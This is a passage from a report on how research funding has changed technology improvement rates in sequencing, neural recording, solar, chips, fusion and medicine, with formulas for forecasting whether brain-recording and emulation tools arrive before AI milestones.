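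The Human Genome Project also contributed indirectly by paying for a finished human genome. The new machines used a cheap method, but it produced short fragments that were difficult to assemble from scratch. Researchers could match the fragments to the finished genome, which made the method useful.

Sequencing costs fell fastest when NHGRI's budget for its sequencing centers was around 40% below its peak, so total spending does not explain the timing. The budget fell from a peak of $199 million in 2002 to about $123 million in 2008 and $110 million in 2011.

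How NHGRI spent the money may have mattered more than the amount. Grant reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which includes NHGRI, tended to see technology development as a side activity that did not deserve its own grant, so NIH set up a separate review panel for genome research. The 2004 program set milestones and funded both low-risk improvements and risky new ideas, in universities and companies. It also recruited outsiders, and 35 of the 67 investigators who won awards between 2004 and 2013 had never received NIH funding before.

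The sequencing centers were demanding customers for inventors. They bought new machines early, told manufacturers what was wrong with them, and reported their costs every few months. But combining production with invention was difficult. Richard Myers, who worked on the project, recalled that changing any step in a working production line disrupted output, so centers needed a separate development team close by.

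### The BRAIN Initiative

The BRAIN Initiative, announced by the United States in 2013, is the closest equivalent for neural recording. Congress pays for it partly through NIH's regular budget and partly through the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law that set a different amount for each year through fiscal 2026. The figures below come from the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget* and, for 2026, from the Society for Neuroscience's *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026).

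| Fiscal year | Total budget | From the Cures Act |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $620 million | $152 million |
| 2023 | $680 million | $450 million |
| 2024 | $402 million | $172 million |
| 2025 | $321 million | $91 million |
| 2026 | $429 million | $195 million |

The BRAIN Initiative's Cures Act money has run out. The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* reports that 150 organizations asked Congress for $468 million for fiscal 2027. If Congress only maintains the regular budget, the program will receive about $234 million, roughly a third of its 2023 peak. In early December 2026, Congress had still not decided. Temporary funding was due to expire on December 11, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

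The slope test gives no clear answer for the BRAIN Initiative. Stevenson Lab's list of electrode recordings doesn't give separate rates for the years before and after 2013, so only a rough comparison is possible. Electrode arrays could record 250 neurons in 2013. That number would have reached about 770 by 2025 if it had doubled every 7.4 years, or about 1,240 if it had doubled every 5.2 years. The largest recordings now include several thousand neurons, but these are record-setting results, often achieved with several probes at once, whereas 250 was what a good array could record in 2013.

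The faster growth also owes much to other funders. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, Wellcome, the Gatsby Charitable Foundation and the Allen Institute paid about $5.5 million for the collaboration that produced the original Neuropixels probe, whose successors were used for most of the largest electrode recordings. That sum is less than 1% of the BRAIN Initiative's budget for 2023 alone. The comparison is a little unfair, because the probe relied on a chip industry that had already spent vastly more on manufacturing. Still, a small project to build a specific device seems to have raised the neuron count more than a large program with many aims.

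The BRAIN Initiative has always had goals besides recording more neurons. Its current priorities include an atlas of brain cell types, brain mapping, tools for reaching particular kinds of cells, and studies of behavior. It could succeed at all of these without changing the electrode trend. By this report's definition, much of its spending was general support for neuroscience rather than targeted funding.

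The budget cuts may eventually provide a better test. Between 2023 and 2025 the budget fell by $359 million, all of it from the Cures Act. Congress had set those amounts years earlier, so the cuts were not a response to results. If the money was driving progress, neural recording should improve more slowly after 2024. But if the delay is similar to the one in sequencing, the effect may not show up until the 2030s, and private spending on implants could hide it.

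### Solar panels

Governments supported solar power by funding research and subsidizing panel buyers. *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) tried to separate the two effects. The cost of panels fell by about 97% between 1980 and 2012, or about 10% a year.

They wrote the cost of a panel as an equation whose variables included its efficiency, the amount and price of silicon in it, the share of panels that were usable, and the size of the factory. They then calculated how much each variable had contributed to the fall in cost. Greater efficiency contributed the most, almost a quarter. They also attributed each change to a broader cause, such as research, larger factories or learning from production.

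Research and development was the most important broad cause over the whole period, though economies of scale became nearly as important after 2001. Learning from production mattered less. Kavlak and colleagues credited policies that expanded the market with about 60% of the total fall, because a growing market led companies to build larger factories and pay for their own research. Assigning improvements to these causes relies on judgment, since a better production method can come from a laboratory, a factory floor or both.

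The decomposition explains an average rate but does not show that subsidies made the curve steeper. In the mid-2000s they had the opposite effect, because demand grew faster than the supply of purified silicon and panel prices stopped falling until new silicon plants opened. A similar shortage could affect any safety tool that receives a sudden increase in funding. Tripling the budget for brain implants, for example, would not immediately increase the number of trained surgeons or specialized factories.

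### Computer chips

Computer chips would fail a naive version of the slope test. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s to the 2010s, with no lasting change in slope, while research spending grew enormously. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that achieving the same rate took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. The researcher numbers are companies' research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers, not direct headcounts.

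The extra researchers did make a difference, since each improvement was harder to find than the last. By the simplest calculation, a workforce of the 1971 size facing the problems of 2014 would have produced a rate of about 2% a year instead of 35%. But a workforce that had stayed that small would have used up the easy ideas more slowly, so its rate in 2014 would probably have been between those figures.

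Research effort on chips grew 18-fold over 43 years, doubling about every ten years. Chip companies could afford this because each generation of chips sold well enough to pay for the next. If neural recording follows a similar pattern, a constant budget would not maintain the present rate of improvement, and a budget that falls by half would slow it further. Nobody has estimated how much research effort the electrode trend has required, so its sensitivity to funding is unknown.

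### Wartime production

Because lower prices also increase demand, the correlation between production and cost can mislead. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer explain the problem using a model by the economist William Nordhaus, in which

c = c₀ Z^(−b) e^(−at)

Here c is the cost, Z is cumulative production, b is the effect of experience and a is the rate at which cost falls for unrelated reasons. Demand grows at rate d on its own, and each 1% fall in price raises it by ε percent. If production grows exponentially, an analyst who compares cost with cumulative production will measure a Wright's law exponent of

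(a + bd) / (aε + d)

Suppose experience has no effect on cost (b = 0), cost falls by 5% a year, demand grows by 10% a year and ε is 1. The formula gives an exponent of one-third, so cost appears to fall by about 21% with each doubling of production. That is close to the typical figure for Wright's law, even though increased production caused none of the fall.

Wartime production helps show whether making more of a product lowers its cost. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, studied American military production in the Second World War, when orders depended mainly on what the armed forces needed and much less on price. US defense spending rose almost 30-fold between 1940 and 1942. Production of many items then leveled off or fell before the war ended, so cumulative production did not simply grow in step with time.

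The wartime data include monthly records of labor hours for 152 aircraft, ships and vehicles (some from single factories), early and late costs for 523 products, and ten series of contract prices. Production of one of the vehicles, a Ford armored car, began in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and had fallen sharply by the following spring. The labor needed for each car kept falling even then, which suggests that accumulated experience mattered, and not just the savings from producing a lot at once.

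Across all three sets of records, experience and the passage of time explained roughly equal shares of the fall in cost. The effect of experience varied widely between products. Lafond and colleagues therefore conclude that large orders can speed up cost reductions, but probably only for products whose costs have fallen as production grew in the past.

Other studies of the same period disagree about the details. A study of a Boeing B-17 bomber plant found that productivity stopped growing when production slowed, which does not fit the Ford example or the wider data. Another found that Liberty ships, a standard type of cargo ship, needed less labor mostly because the shipyards had acquired more equipment. Many contracts gave companies little reason to cut costs, so stronger incentives might have produced larger savings.

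The equal split may not hold in peacetime. Production grew extraordinarily fast during the war, and if it grew more slowly, experience would contribute less each year even with the same effect per doubling. However, the time trend may include improvements that the war effort brought to all factories at once, in which case the spending achieved more than half of the reduction.

A more basic limitation for neural recording is that these factories were making more copies of an existing design. Ordering a million of today's probes would probably make them much cheaper, but would not by itself produce a probe that records more neurons without killing them.

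### Programs that missed their goals

Successful programs are easier to find because people write more about them, so it is worth looking at some that fell short.

Fusion energy has a clear measure of progress called the triple product, which is the density of the hot fuel multiplied by its temperature and by how long it holds its heat. The triple product doubled about every two years from around 1970 to the mid-1990s, roughly as fast as computer chips improved. But the record for machines that confine the fuel with magnets, set in Japan in the 1990s, then stood for more than 20 years.

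The main reason is that the next improvement seemed to require a much larger machine. Seven partners, including the European Union and the United States, agreed in 2006 to build ITER in France. They expected it to start operating in 2016 and to cost about €5 billion. A plan announced in 2024 moved the start of research to 2034, and by then the cost had passed €20 billion. Researchers get few chances to learn from their mistakes when a single experiment takes nearly three decades to build.

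Underfunding also contributed to fusion's slow progress. A 1980 US law called for a demonstration fusion plant by about 2000 and assumed some $20 billion of spending, which Congress never provided. Fusion is therefore only partly an example of heavy spending that failed. A separate American project, the National Ignition Facility, was funded, at a cost of $3.5 billion. Its goal was to get more energy out of a fuel pellet than its lasers delivered to it. It was meant to do this by 2012 and succeeded in December 2022, ten years late.

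An HIV vaccine has proved even harder to develop. In 1984 the US health secretary hoped to have one ready for testing in about two years, and in 1997 President Clinton called for a vaccine within a decade. For much of the 2000s and 2010s, the world spent around $800 million a year trying to develop one. The best result, reported in 2009, came from a vaccine that reduced infections by about 31% in a trial of over 16,000 volunteers in Thailand. A follow-up trial in South Africa stopped in 2020 because its version of the vaccine did not work.

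HIV mutates quickly, and because almost nobody's immune system clears it, vaccine researchers have no natural example of success to copy. They also lack a reliable laboratory measure of whether a vaccine is getting better, so each real test requires thousands of people and several years. Meanwhile, a preventive drug injected twice a year has achieved much of what the vaccine was for. In a 2024 trial, none of the more than 2,000 young women who received it became infected.

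The US "war on cancer" began with a law that President Nixon signed in 1971. In the mid-1980s the National Cancer Institute set a goal of halving the cancer death rate by 2000. By 2000 its budget had reached $3.3 billion a year, but the age-adjusted death rate had fallen by only about 6% since 1985. The rate has since fallen much further, partly because fewer people smoke. Cancer is many diseases, so a treatment that works against one may do nothing for the others.

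### What the fast cases had in common

The table summarizes how each curve behaved.

| Case | Money or effort | What happened to progress |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | $2.7 billion for the genome project, then technology grants from 2004 | Large jump from 2008 to 2011, then slower than before |
| Neural recording | BRAIN Initiative budget of $321–680 million a year since 2022 | Possibly faster, but with no clear break in 2013 |
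| Solar panels | Public research and subsidized buyers | Cost fell about 10% a year over three decades |
| Computer chips | 18 times as much research effort | Steady rate for four decades |
| Wartime production | Almost 30-fold rise in defense spending in two years | Large cost falls, about half due to experience |
| Magnetic fusion | More than €20 billion for ITER alone | Fast for 25 years, then no new record for over 20 |
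| HIV vaccine | Around $800 million a year | One partial success, no approved vaccine |
| Cancer | $3.3 billion a year by 2000 | Death rate down 6% against a goal of 50% |

Sequencing, chips and solar panels had several advantages that the failed programmes mostly lacked. One was a measure of progress that people could check often and cheaply: the cost of a genome, the number of transistors on a chip or the price per watt. Fusion had a good measure too, but checking for further improvement meant building a new machine.

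Sequencing and chipmaking also had competition. Several sequencing methods reached the market within a few years, so progress did not depend on choosing the right one in advance. Chip companies mostly used the same basic design but competed fiercely to improve it. However, HIV researchers also tried many vaccines, so variety is not enough if none of the methods works.

DNA sequencing and transistors were both far from hard physical limits. Sequencing in 2001 cost more than 100,000 times as much as it would in 2022, and transistors could keep shrinking for decades before they approached the size of atoms.

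Finally, people wanted to buy the early, imperfect versions. Satellites and remote telephone stations used solar panels long before homeowners could afford them, and laboratories could do useful work with a genome that cost $100,000 to sequence. These sales helped pay for further improvements. By contrast, a fusion machine that produces slightly too little energy generates no electricity to sell, and there is little demand for a vaccine that prevents a third of infections.

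These patterns come from a few famous cases, and common features are easy to find once we know which cases succeeded. Cancer research is a counterexample. Patients and insurers have always paid for partly effective treatments, but the programme still missed its goal by a wide margin.

### Which of these neural recording has

Neural recording clearly has competing methods. Electrodes, calcium imaging and voltage imaging are all improving, and they have different weaknesses.

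Neural recording has a weaker measure of progress than DNA sequencing, since a neuron count ignores tissue damage and other flaws. Its records are also informal. The main list of electrode recordings depends on one laboratory and its readers, whereas NHGRI required its sequencing centers to report costs regularly in an agreed format. A funder could fix this cheaply by requiring grantees to report a few standard figures for every device, such as neurons recorded, neurons destroyed and cost.

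Intermediate products have buyers, but the market is small. Neuroscience laboratories buy probes, and implants can help paralyzed people communicate. Those patients can benefit from recordings of about a hundred neurons, so sales to them reward safety and durability more than the ability to record a million neurons. Progress also spreads less easily between species than it did in DNA sequencing. The same machine can read the DNA of a chicken, a honeybee or a person, but Schons explains that recording methods often need a new breakthrough for each species. Some animals can't yet be genetically modified to make their neurons glow, and in others the neurons are too deep for a microscope to reach.

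Physical limits are the biggest difference between neural recording and sequencing. Scattered light, heat and tissue damage already restrict current recording methods at neuron counts far below those of a mouse or human brain. More money can improve a probe, but it cannot stop brain tissue from scattering light. For a distant threshold such as whole-brain recording, the sequencing record therefore favors funding several new methods over spending more on current ones. If the new methods take as long to reach the market as the single-molecule and nanopore sequencers did, grants awarded in 2027 would produce usable devices between 2038 and 2047.

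## What economists have measured about research money

Funders tend to choose fields that already look promising, so some economists have looked for cases where funding rose or fell for reasons unrelated to a field's prospects. If a field happened to get more money and then produced more than a similar field without the increase, the money was probably the cause.

### Health grants near the cutoff

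The way NIH ranks grant proposals creates many such cases. Each panel of scientists scores proposals on one topic, such as how cells signal to each other. Most NIH institutes cover one kind of disease, and each institute then funds its best-ranked proposals until its budget runs out. Proposals just above the cutoff are much like those just below it, so which fields get the last few grants is partly luck.

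*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) used this luck to estimate how grants affect patenting by companies. Suppose a field has five proposals near the cutoff, each for $2 million. If half succeed on average, the field can expect $5 million. If three succeed, it gets $6 million, and the extra $1 million is a windfall. Azoulay and colleagues calculated these windfalls for 14,085 combinations of institute, topic and year, covering 153,076 grants between 1980 and 2005. They then counted later company patents in each area, including patents that did not cite the funded research. If the grants had only replaced research that companies would have paid for anyway, the windfalls would not have raised this total.

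An extra $10 million led to 2.7 more patents, or about one patent for every two or three grants. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from about zero to 5.3. A comparison that used all changes in funding gave 3.2 patents with a much narrower range, but it is more open to the objection that promising fields attract more money.

Half of the patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for. For a funder who cares about only one tool, much of the benefit would therefore go to other subjects, though the tool would also gain from money others spend on other subjects. The estimate leaves out grants for which NIH chose the topic, so it describes the effect of giving scientists more money for subjects they picked themselves, which is not quite what a funder of neural recording or brain mapping wants to know.

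The patents took a long time to appear. Within ten years, only 20% of the grants awarded between 1980 and 1985 had produced research cited in a patent. For grants from the early 1990s, the share was on course to reach almost 40%, so the delay may be getting shorter. Even after 20 years, fewer than 5% of grants had produced research cited in a patent on an approved drug.

Brain research may be slower than average. After about 15 years, patents had cited research from over 60% of the grants made by the infectious disease institute, but from only 20% of those made by the National Institute of Mental Health. Azoulay and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank how well the institutes spend their money, since some fields are easier to patent in than others.

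### Government research and national productivity

Patents miss many of the benefits of research, so other economists have looked at productivity, which is how much businesses produce from a given amount of labor and capital. In *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023), Fieldhouse and Mertens studied the budgets of the five main US research funders: the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy, NASA, NIH and the National Science Foundation. According to Clancy's *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, they found 218 unusually large changes in these budgets and read documents from the time to learn why each happened. They excluded changes made in response to the economy, such as stimulus spending in a recession, then used quarterly data from 1948 to 2021 to follow productivity for 15 years after the remaining changes.

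A 1% increase in the government's nondefense research capital (accumulated research spending, minus depreciation) eventually raised productivity by about 0.2%. The effect became clear only after 8 to 15 years. Some of it came from schools, roads and other infrastructure that states and cities built in the same period. Excluding that part, Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate a productivity gain of about 0.11%.

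Government research capital is small, averaging about 6.6% of GDP, so 1% of it is 0.066% of GDP. Spending that much raises output by roughly 0.11% a year. Each dollar therefore returns about $1.67 a year, which is within the published range of 140% to 210%.

Defense research had little lasting effect on productivity within 15 years. Much of it is secret, and more of it goes to developing particular products than to basic science. The benefits might also take more than 15 years to arrive, too long for this method to detect.

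A skeptic could object that Congress spends more when it sees a technological opportunity. Clancy gives the example of Sputnik, which alarmed Americans but also proved that satellites were possible. Fieldhouse and Mertens tried to adjust for this using the share prices of innovative industries, but these are a rough guide to what scientists are about to discover.

Dyèvre (2024) studied individual firms instead, using over 7,000 observations. According to Clancy, Dyèvre compared each firm's patents with those of government agencies to identify the public research relevant to it. A 1% increase in that research was followed by a gain of about 0.024% in the firm's productivity after five years. This figure can't be compared directly with the 0.2% for the whole economy, because one refers to spending and the other to accumulated capital.

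If safety tools follow the timing that Fieldhouse and Mertens found, money that Congress approves in 2027 will show clear results between 2035 and 2042. Safety tools may take less time, though. The delay that Fieldhouse and Mertens measured includes the time businesses across the country take to adopt an invention, but a brain probe or a tracing program has to reach only a few laboratories.

### Research for war

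*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) examines whether public money replaces private research or attracts more of it. Defense budgets rise and fall with wars, elections and terrorist attacks, which affects aerospace far more than textiles. Moretti and colleagues used each country's total spending on defense research and each industry's usual share of it to predict how much the industry would get. They did this for 26 industries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, over 23 years, and separately for French firms from 1980 to 2015.

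A 10% increase in government-funded research led companies to spend 5% to 6% more of their own money on research. In American aerospace in 2002, about $3.0 billion of defense research led to an estimated $1.9 billion of private research. One likely reason is that a laboratory built for a government contract can also serve a company's own projects.

US defense research grew by a third between 2001 and 2004, which by their estimate added only 0.005 percentage points to annual productivity growth, though this is still more than Fieldhouse and Mertens found for defense. Clancy suggests that the industry figures may include some effects of nondefense research, because countries often increase both at once.

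The closest historical equivalent to an emergency program for one set of technologies is the US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which paid companies and universities during the Second World War to work on urgent military problems such as radar. Gross and Sampat compared patenting in places and technologies that received a lot of OSRD money with patenting in those that received little. According to NBER's *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs*, patenting in the heavily funded places surged during the war, fell back to its earlier level when the war ended, and then grew for decades. By 1970, American patenting in the technologies OSRD had supported was more than 50% higher than British or French patenting.

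Most of the later growth was in counties that had already patented heavily in those technologies before the war. An emergency program for a safety tool might likewise work best where strong research groups already exist. It might also disappoint its funders at first, since someone judging the wartime program by patents in the late 1940s could have concluded that the effect had worn off.

### Paying scientists to change subject

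A funder who wants a particular tool needs qualified people to work on it, and most of them are already working on something else. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much money it takes to get scientists to switch topics.

Scientists usually propose their own subjects to NIH, but NIH sometimes sets money aside for a subject it has chosen and invites applications. Myers compared the text of these invitations with the earlier publications of scientists who might apply, using a National Library of Medicine program that gives two documents a high score if they share many topics, especially rare ones. Myers then modeled applying as more attractive if more money is available and fewer rivals are likely to apply, and less attractive if the subject is far from the scientist's earlier work. From who applied for what, Myers could calculate how much extra money makes up for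 a given distance.

NIH had to offer about four times as much expected funding to move a scientist's next project one standard deviation further from their past work. Most people outside the field would hardly notice a shift of that size. Myers gives the example of a team that had tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A very similar next project would be a dengue vaccine in monkeys, and one about a standard deviation further away would be a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV.

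An earlier version of the paper gave the fourfold increase in dollars, as an extra $1 million a year (its abstract is reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science*, 2018). That implies a rise from about $330,000 a year to $1.3 million.

Similarity mattered much more than money in deciding who applied. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to an invitation had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile on whether a scientist applied. This is partly because a single piece of laboratory equipment often costs over $100,000, and expertise in one subject may be of little use in another. Many scientists also like the work they already do.

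NIH staff told Myers that they use these invitations to fund subjects in which NIH has no active grants. Scientists may have had other reasons to avoid such subjects, which could distort the estimate. Myers also measured what the grants produced and found that targeted money seemed to attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

### When trained people are scarce

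Noll (2003), in *Federal R&D in the Antiterrorist Era*, considers a government that increases its research budget when all the scientists and engineers already have jobs. The government can hire more of them only by outbidding other employers. Their pay rises, so every project costs more, and part of the new money buys no additional research.

A simple calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the whole budget goes on pay, and a 1% rise in pay brings e percent more researchers into the field. If the budget grows by a factor of M, the number of researchers grows by a factor of

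M^(e/(1 + e))

and pay accounts for the rest. If e is 1, a tenfold budget hires 3.2 times as many people at 3.2 times the pay. If e is 3, it hires 5.6 times as many at 1.8 times the pay. If e is zero, the field has exactly as many people as before, and they are ten times as well paid.

The scarcity should ease as more people train, but Noll expects this to happen slowly. Training takes years, and students will not choose a career because of a boom they expect to end. Universities may also lack room for them. By the 1990s, about 50% more American undergraduates wanted to major in science or engineering than universities could accommodate. Steady funding therefore probably attracts more people than the same amount spent in a sudden burst. Students have little reason to expect steady funding from the BRAIN Initiative, whose budget fell by more than half between 2023 and 2025.

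Some evidence suggests that the supply of researchers eventually responds to funding. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that increases in nondefense research budgets were followed by more new PhDs in science and engineering and more people working in research. Moretti and colleagues found that private research spending rises, but this is weaker evidence of a supply response because spending also rises when companies pay the same engineers more.

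Noll was mainly concerned with the total amount of research, and he concluded that at full employment, public money mostly changes what researchers work on. Someone who wants faster progress on a safety tool wants that change. The result then depends on how many people could do the work and how different it is from what they do now.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 if neighboring parts of neuroscience, hardware and software are included. If a funder wanted to double the field by moving 500 scientists one standard deviation, and each cost an extra $1 million a year, the total would be $500 million a year on top of ordinary grants, which is more than the entire BRAIN Initiative received in 2026.

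The true cost could be much lower. The NIH figure is for scientists who lead their own laboratories, and a grant to one of them also pays for students and technicians. Some students and technicians in neighboring fields already do similar work, and a company can hire engineers without persuading a professor to change subject. New graduates have no established research to give up. But money cannot quickly produce someone with ten years' experience preparing brain tissue, so increasing the budget tenfold next year would not produce ten times as much work.

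### From a budget to an improvement rate

None of these studies measured how funding changes a performance curve. They counted patents, productivity, private spending or applications, and a field can produce twice as many patents without its main technology improving twice as fast. To get from a budget to an improvement rate, we have to assume a relationship. The simplest is

new rate = old rate × M^β

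where M is the factor by which total spending on the technology grows and β is an exponent that describes how strongly progress responds. The rate here is the continuously compounded rate k. The formula assumes that each research success improves the technology by the same percentage, so that twice as many successes a year double the rate.

If β is 0.5, a tenfold increase in budget multiplies the rate by 10^0.5, or about 3.2. The table shows how other exponents would affect electrode recording, starting from a doubling time of 5.2 years.

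| Exponent β | Rate after a tenfold budget | New doubling time for electrodes | Budget needed to double the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 times | 4.1 years | 1,024 times |
| 0.25 | 1.8 times | 2.9 years | 16 times |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 1.6 years | 4 times |
| 0.75 | 5.6 times | 0.9 years | 2.5 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 0.5 years | 2 times |

The exponent of 0.5 is an assumption, and the evidence does not narrow it down much. The most relevant estimate, from Azoulay and colleagues, is 2.7 patents per $10 million, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.44 for an average research area. The 95% range for that exponent is about zero to 0.88, and their other methods gave exponents between 0.52 and 0.87.

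Those values describe small changes around the average, and a tenfold increase is far outside the data. An average area received about $41 million and had 24.8 related patents. Ten times the money would produce 2.7 times as many patents if an exponent of 0.44 holds at any scale, or 4.9 times as many if each extra $10 million keeps producing 2.7 patents. We can't determine from the study which assumption is right.

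Dyèvre's result can also be converted into an exponent. Clancy points out that US income per person has grown by about 1.8% a year, so a productivity gain of 0.024% from 1% more research is 1.3% of a year's growth, which would mean an exponent of 1.3, higher than any in the table. But the gain appeared after five years, and if the extra spending lasted for all five, the exponent is only about 0.3. Clancy advises against taking the calculation too seriously. The formula relates annual research spending to the growth rate of productivity, so it can't use the 0.11 from Fieldhouse and Mertens, which relates accumulated research to the level of productivity.

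β also depends on how scarce researchers are. If pay has to rise in proportion to the number of researchers (e is 1), β is 0.5 even if every new researcher is as productive as the existing ones. If output also grows only with the square root of the number of researchers, because they duplicate each other's work or have worse ideas, β falls to 0.25. In a field as small as brain emulation, β seems likely to be low for the first few years and higher after new people have trained.

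The faster rate might not last on a constant budget, since chipmakers needed 18 times as many researchers just to keep their rate steady.

M is the total spending from all funders. If a foundation provides a tenth of the money for a technology and increases its contribution tenfold, the total grows only 1.9-fold. With an exponent of 0.5, the rate rises by 38%.

The delay before research pays off reduces the benefit further. At its present rate, electrode recording would take about 35 years to improve 100-fold. If a tenfold budget tripled the rate immediately, that would fall to 11 years. If the rate tripled only after ten years, the improvement would take 18 years.

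## Calculating whether a slow technology arrives in time

A forecaster needs four numbers to judge whether a tool will be ready in time: its present level, its threshold, its doubling time and the years left before the deadline. If the threshold is fixed,

time needed = doubling time × log₂(threshold / present level)

required speed-up = time needed / time left

If the required speed-up is 1 or less, the tool arrives in time at its present rate. If the required speed-up is 3, the doubling time has to be a third of its present value from today onward.

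Suppose a safety plan needs electrodes that record every neuron in a human brain. Going from 10,000 neurons to 86 billion takes 23 doublings, which would take about 120 years at the current 5.2 years per doubling. To get there in ten years, electrode recording would have to improve 12 times as fast as it does now, doubling about every five months. That is close to the recent pace of METR's time horizon for AI.

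The table repeats the calculation for other goals. Its three deadlines are mid-2028 (the median forecast for automated programming described earlier), ten years from December 2026, and twenty years from December 2026.

| Goal | Doublings needed | Years at present rate | Speed-up for mid-2028 | Speed-up with 10 years left | Speed-up with 20 years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes: from 200 to 1,000 neurons in a person | 2.3 | 12 | 8 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
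| Electrodes: from 10,000 to one million neurons | 6.6 | 35 | 23 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| Electrodes: from 10,000 to a mouse brain | 12.8 | 66 | 44 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| Electrodes: from 10,000 to a human brain | 23 | 120 | 80 | 12 | 6 |
| Imaging: from one million neurons to a mouse brain | 6.1 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Imaging: from one million neurons to a human brain | 16.4 | 26 | 17 | 2.6 | 1.3 |

Whether a tool arrives in time depends far more on what it has to do than on the exact doubling time. Published doubling times for electrodes differ by a factor of about two, but recording a whole human brain would take ten times as long to achieve as recording 1,000 neurons in a person. A brain-computer interface that gives an AI system richer feedback might need to record only 1,000 neurons. Reaching that goal in ten years would require electrodes to improve just 20% faster than they do now.

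Even the modest goal may be harder than it looks, because the number of neurons recorded in people seems to have doubled only about every ten years since 2006. At that pace, reaching 1,000 neurons would take about 23 years, so doing it in ten would require a 2.3-fold speed-up.

Once a target is very distant, its exact size matters much less. A plan that needed only half the neurons in the human brain would save one doubling, or 5 years out of 120, and one that needed a tenth would save 17 years.

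The imaging rows assume that the trend can continue despite scattered light, but it probably can't. They also start from today, while the earlier projection started from the record set in 2021. That record has barely improved since then, so the same doubling time now gives 2036 for the mouse brain instead of 2031.

A sudden drop in cost can make a forecast based on the historical rate wrong. To map a mouse brain for $1 billion, researchers would have to cut the cost per neuron from about $1,000 to $14, which would take about 33 years at the historical rate. If PATHFINDER's 80-fold saving on proofreading holds up across a whole brain, proofreading would cost about $12.50 per neuron and imaging would add $3 to $4, for a total of about $16, already close to the target.

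The required speed-up also grows if the faster progress takes time to begin. If the tool continues at its old rate for D years and only then speeds up, it needs a speed-up of

(time needed − D) / (time left − D)

For recording a human brain within ten years, a five-year wait raises the required speed-up from 12 to 23.

### When the requirement keeps rising

Some tools have to keep pace with AI instead of reaching a fixed level. Suppose the requirement grows as R(0)e^(gt) and the tool improves as Q(0)e^(kt). The ratio between them after t years is

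R(t) / Q(t) = (R(0) / Q(0)) e^((g − k)t)

If k is smaller than g, this ratio grows every year, however good the tool was at the start. If k is larger than g, a tool that starts behind catches up after

ln(R(0) / Q(0)) / (k − g)

years. For example, suppose people want to verify all new software, the amount of new software doubles every year, and the amount they can verify doubles every two years. If they can verify everything today, they will be able to verify half of it in two years and a quarter in four. Starting with eight times the capacity they need would postpone the shortfall by six years but would not prevent it.

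An implant that helps people keep up with AI faces the same problem. If its performance had to double every year, electrode recording would need to improve 5.2 times as fast as it does now to keep the gap from growing, and even faster to close it.

People can sometimes turn a moving requirement into a fixed one. For example, if they verify only the program that controls access to an AI system, the amount of other software no longer matters. A small access-control program can stay the same size as AI improves, although attackers using AI may still find weaknesses that the proof does not cover.

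### From a date to a probability

The dates in the table are central estimates, and the forecast-error formula from Farmer and Lafond makes it possible to say how likely each one is. Let F be the factor by which the tool has to improve and τ the number of years left. On a logarithmic scale, the tool has to advance by ln F, and the trend predicts that it will advance by kτ. The typical error in that prediction is

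σ = √(2K² (τ + τ²/m))

where K is the size of a typical yearly shock and m is the number of yearly changes on record. The 2 allows for shocks that persist from one year to the next. Dividing the expected surplus or shortfall by the typical error gives

z = (kτ − ln F) / σ

The normal distribution then converts z into the probability that the tool will be ready. This probability is 16% when z is −1, 50% when z is 0, and 84% when z is 1.

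For electrodes, k is 0.133, K is about 0.12, and the records since 1990 provide about 35 yearly changes. Going from 200 neurons to 1,000 in ten years is a fivefold improvement, which requires an advance of ln 5, or 1.61. The expected advance on trend is 1.33, with a typical error of 0.61, so z is −0.45 and the probability of reaching 1,000 neurons within ten years is 32%.

| Improvement needed | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 30 years |
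|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold (1,000 neurons in a person) | 32% | 87% | 97% |
| 100-fold (one million neurons) | Almost zero | 2% | 32% |
| 8.6 million-fold (human brain) | Almost zero | Almost zero | Almost zero |

The near-zero entries apply only if the present trend continues. Someone who believes there is a 5% chance of a completely new recording method within ten years should put the chance of recording a million neurons by then at about 5%. For distant thresholds, nearly all of the probability comes from a switch to a new method, and past data on electrodes are almost no help in estimating how likely that is.

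Because the deadline is also uncertain, a forecaster can multiply the probability of each possible deadline by the chance that the tool is ready by then, and add the results. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the deadline is mid-2028, a 25% chance that it is ten years away and a 25% chance that it is twenty years away. The fivefold improvement then has about a 30% chance of arriving in time, and almost all of that chance comes from the two later deadlines.

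Using the average deadline instead would give the wrong answer. The average is a little over eight years, and the tool has only a 17% chance of being ready by then. Work on a slow tool can therefore make sense even for someone who expects AGI soon, as long as they think a much later date is possible.

### Sandberg's model of emulation

Emulation is harder to forecast because it depends on several technologies at once. To account for all of them, Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, ran a simple model 100,000 times with randomly chosen inputs and counted how often emulation arrived by each date.

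In the model, a project needs enough computing power, a way to scan a whole human brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working program. Each run chooses the inputs as follows:

1. It picks how much detail an emulation needs, which determines the computing power required. The central assumption is a detailed electrical model of each neuron.
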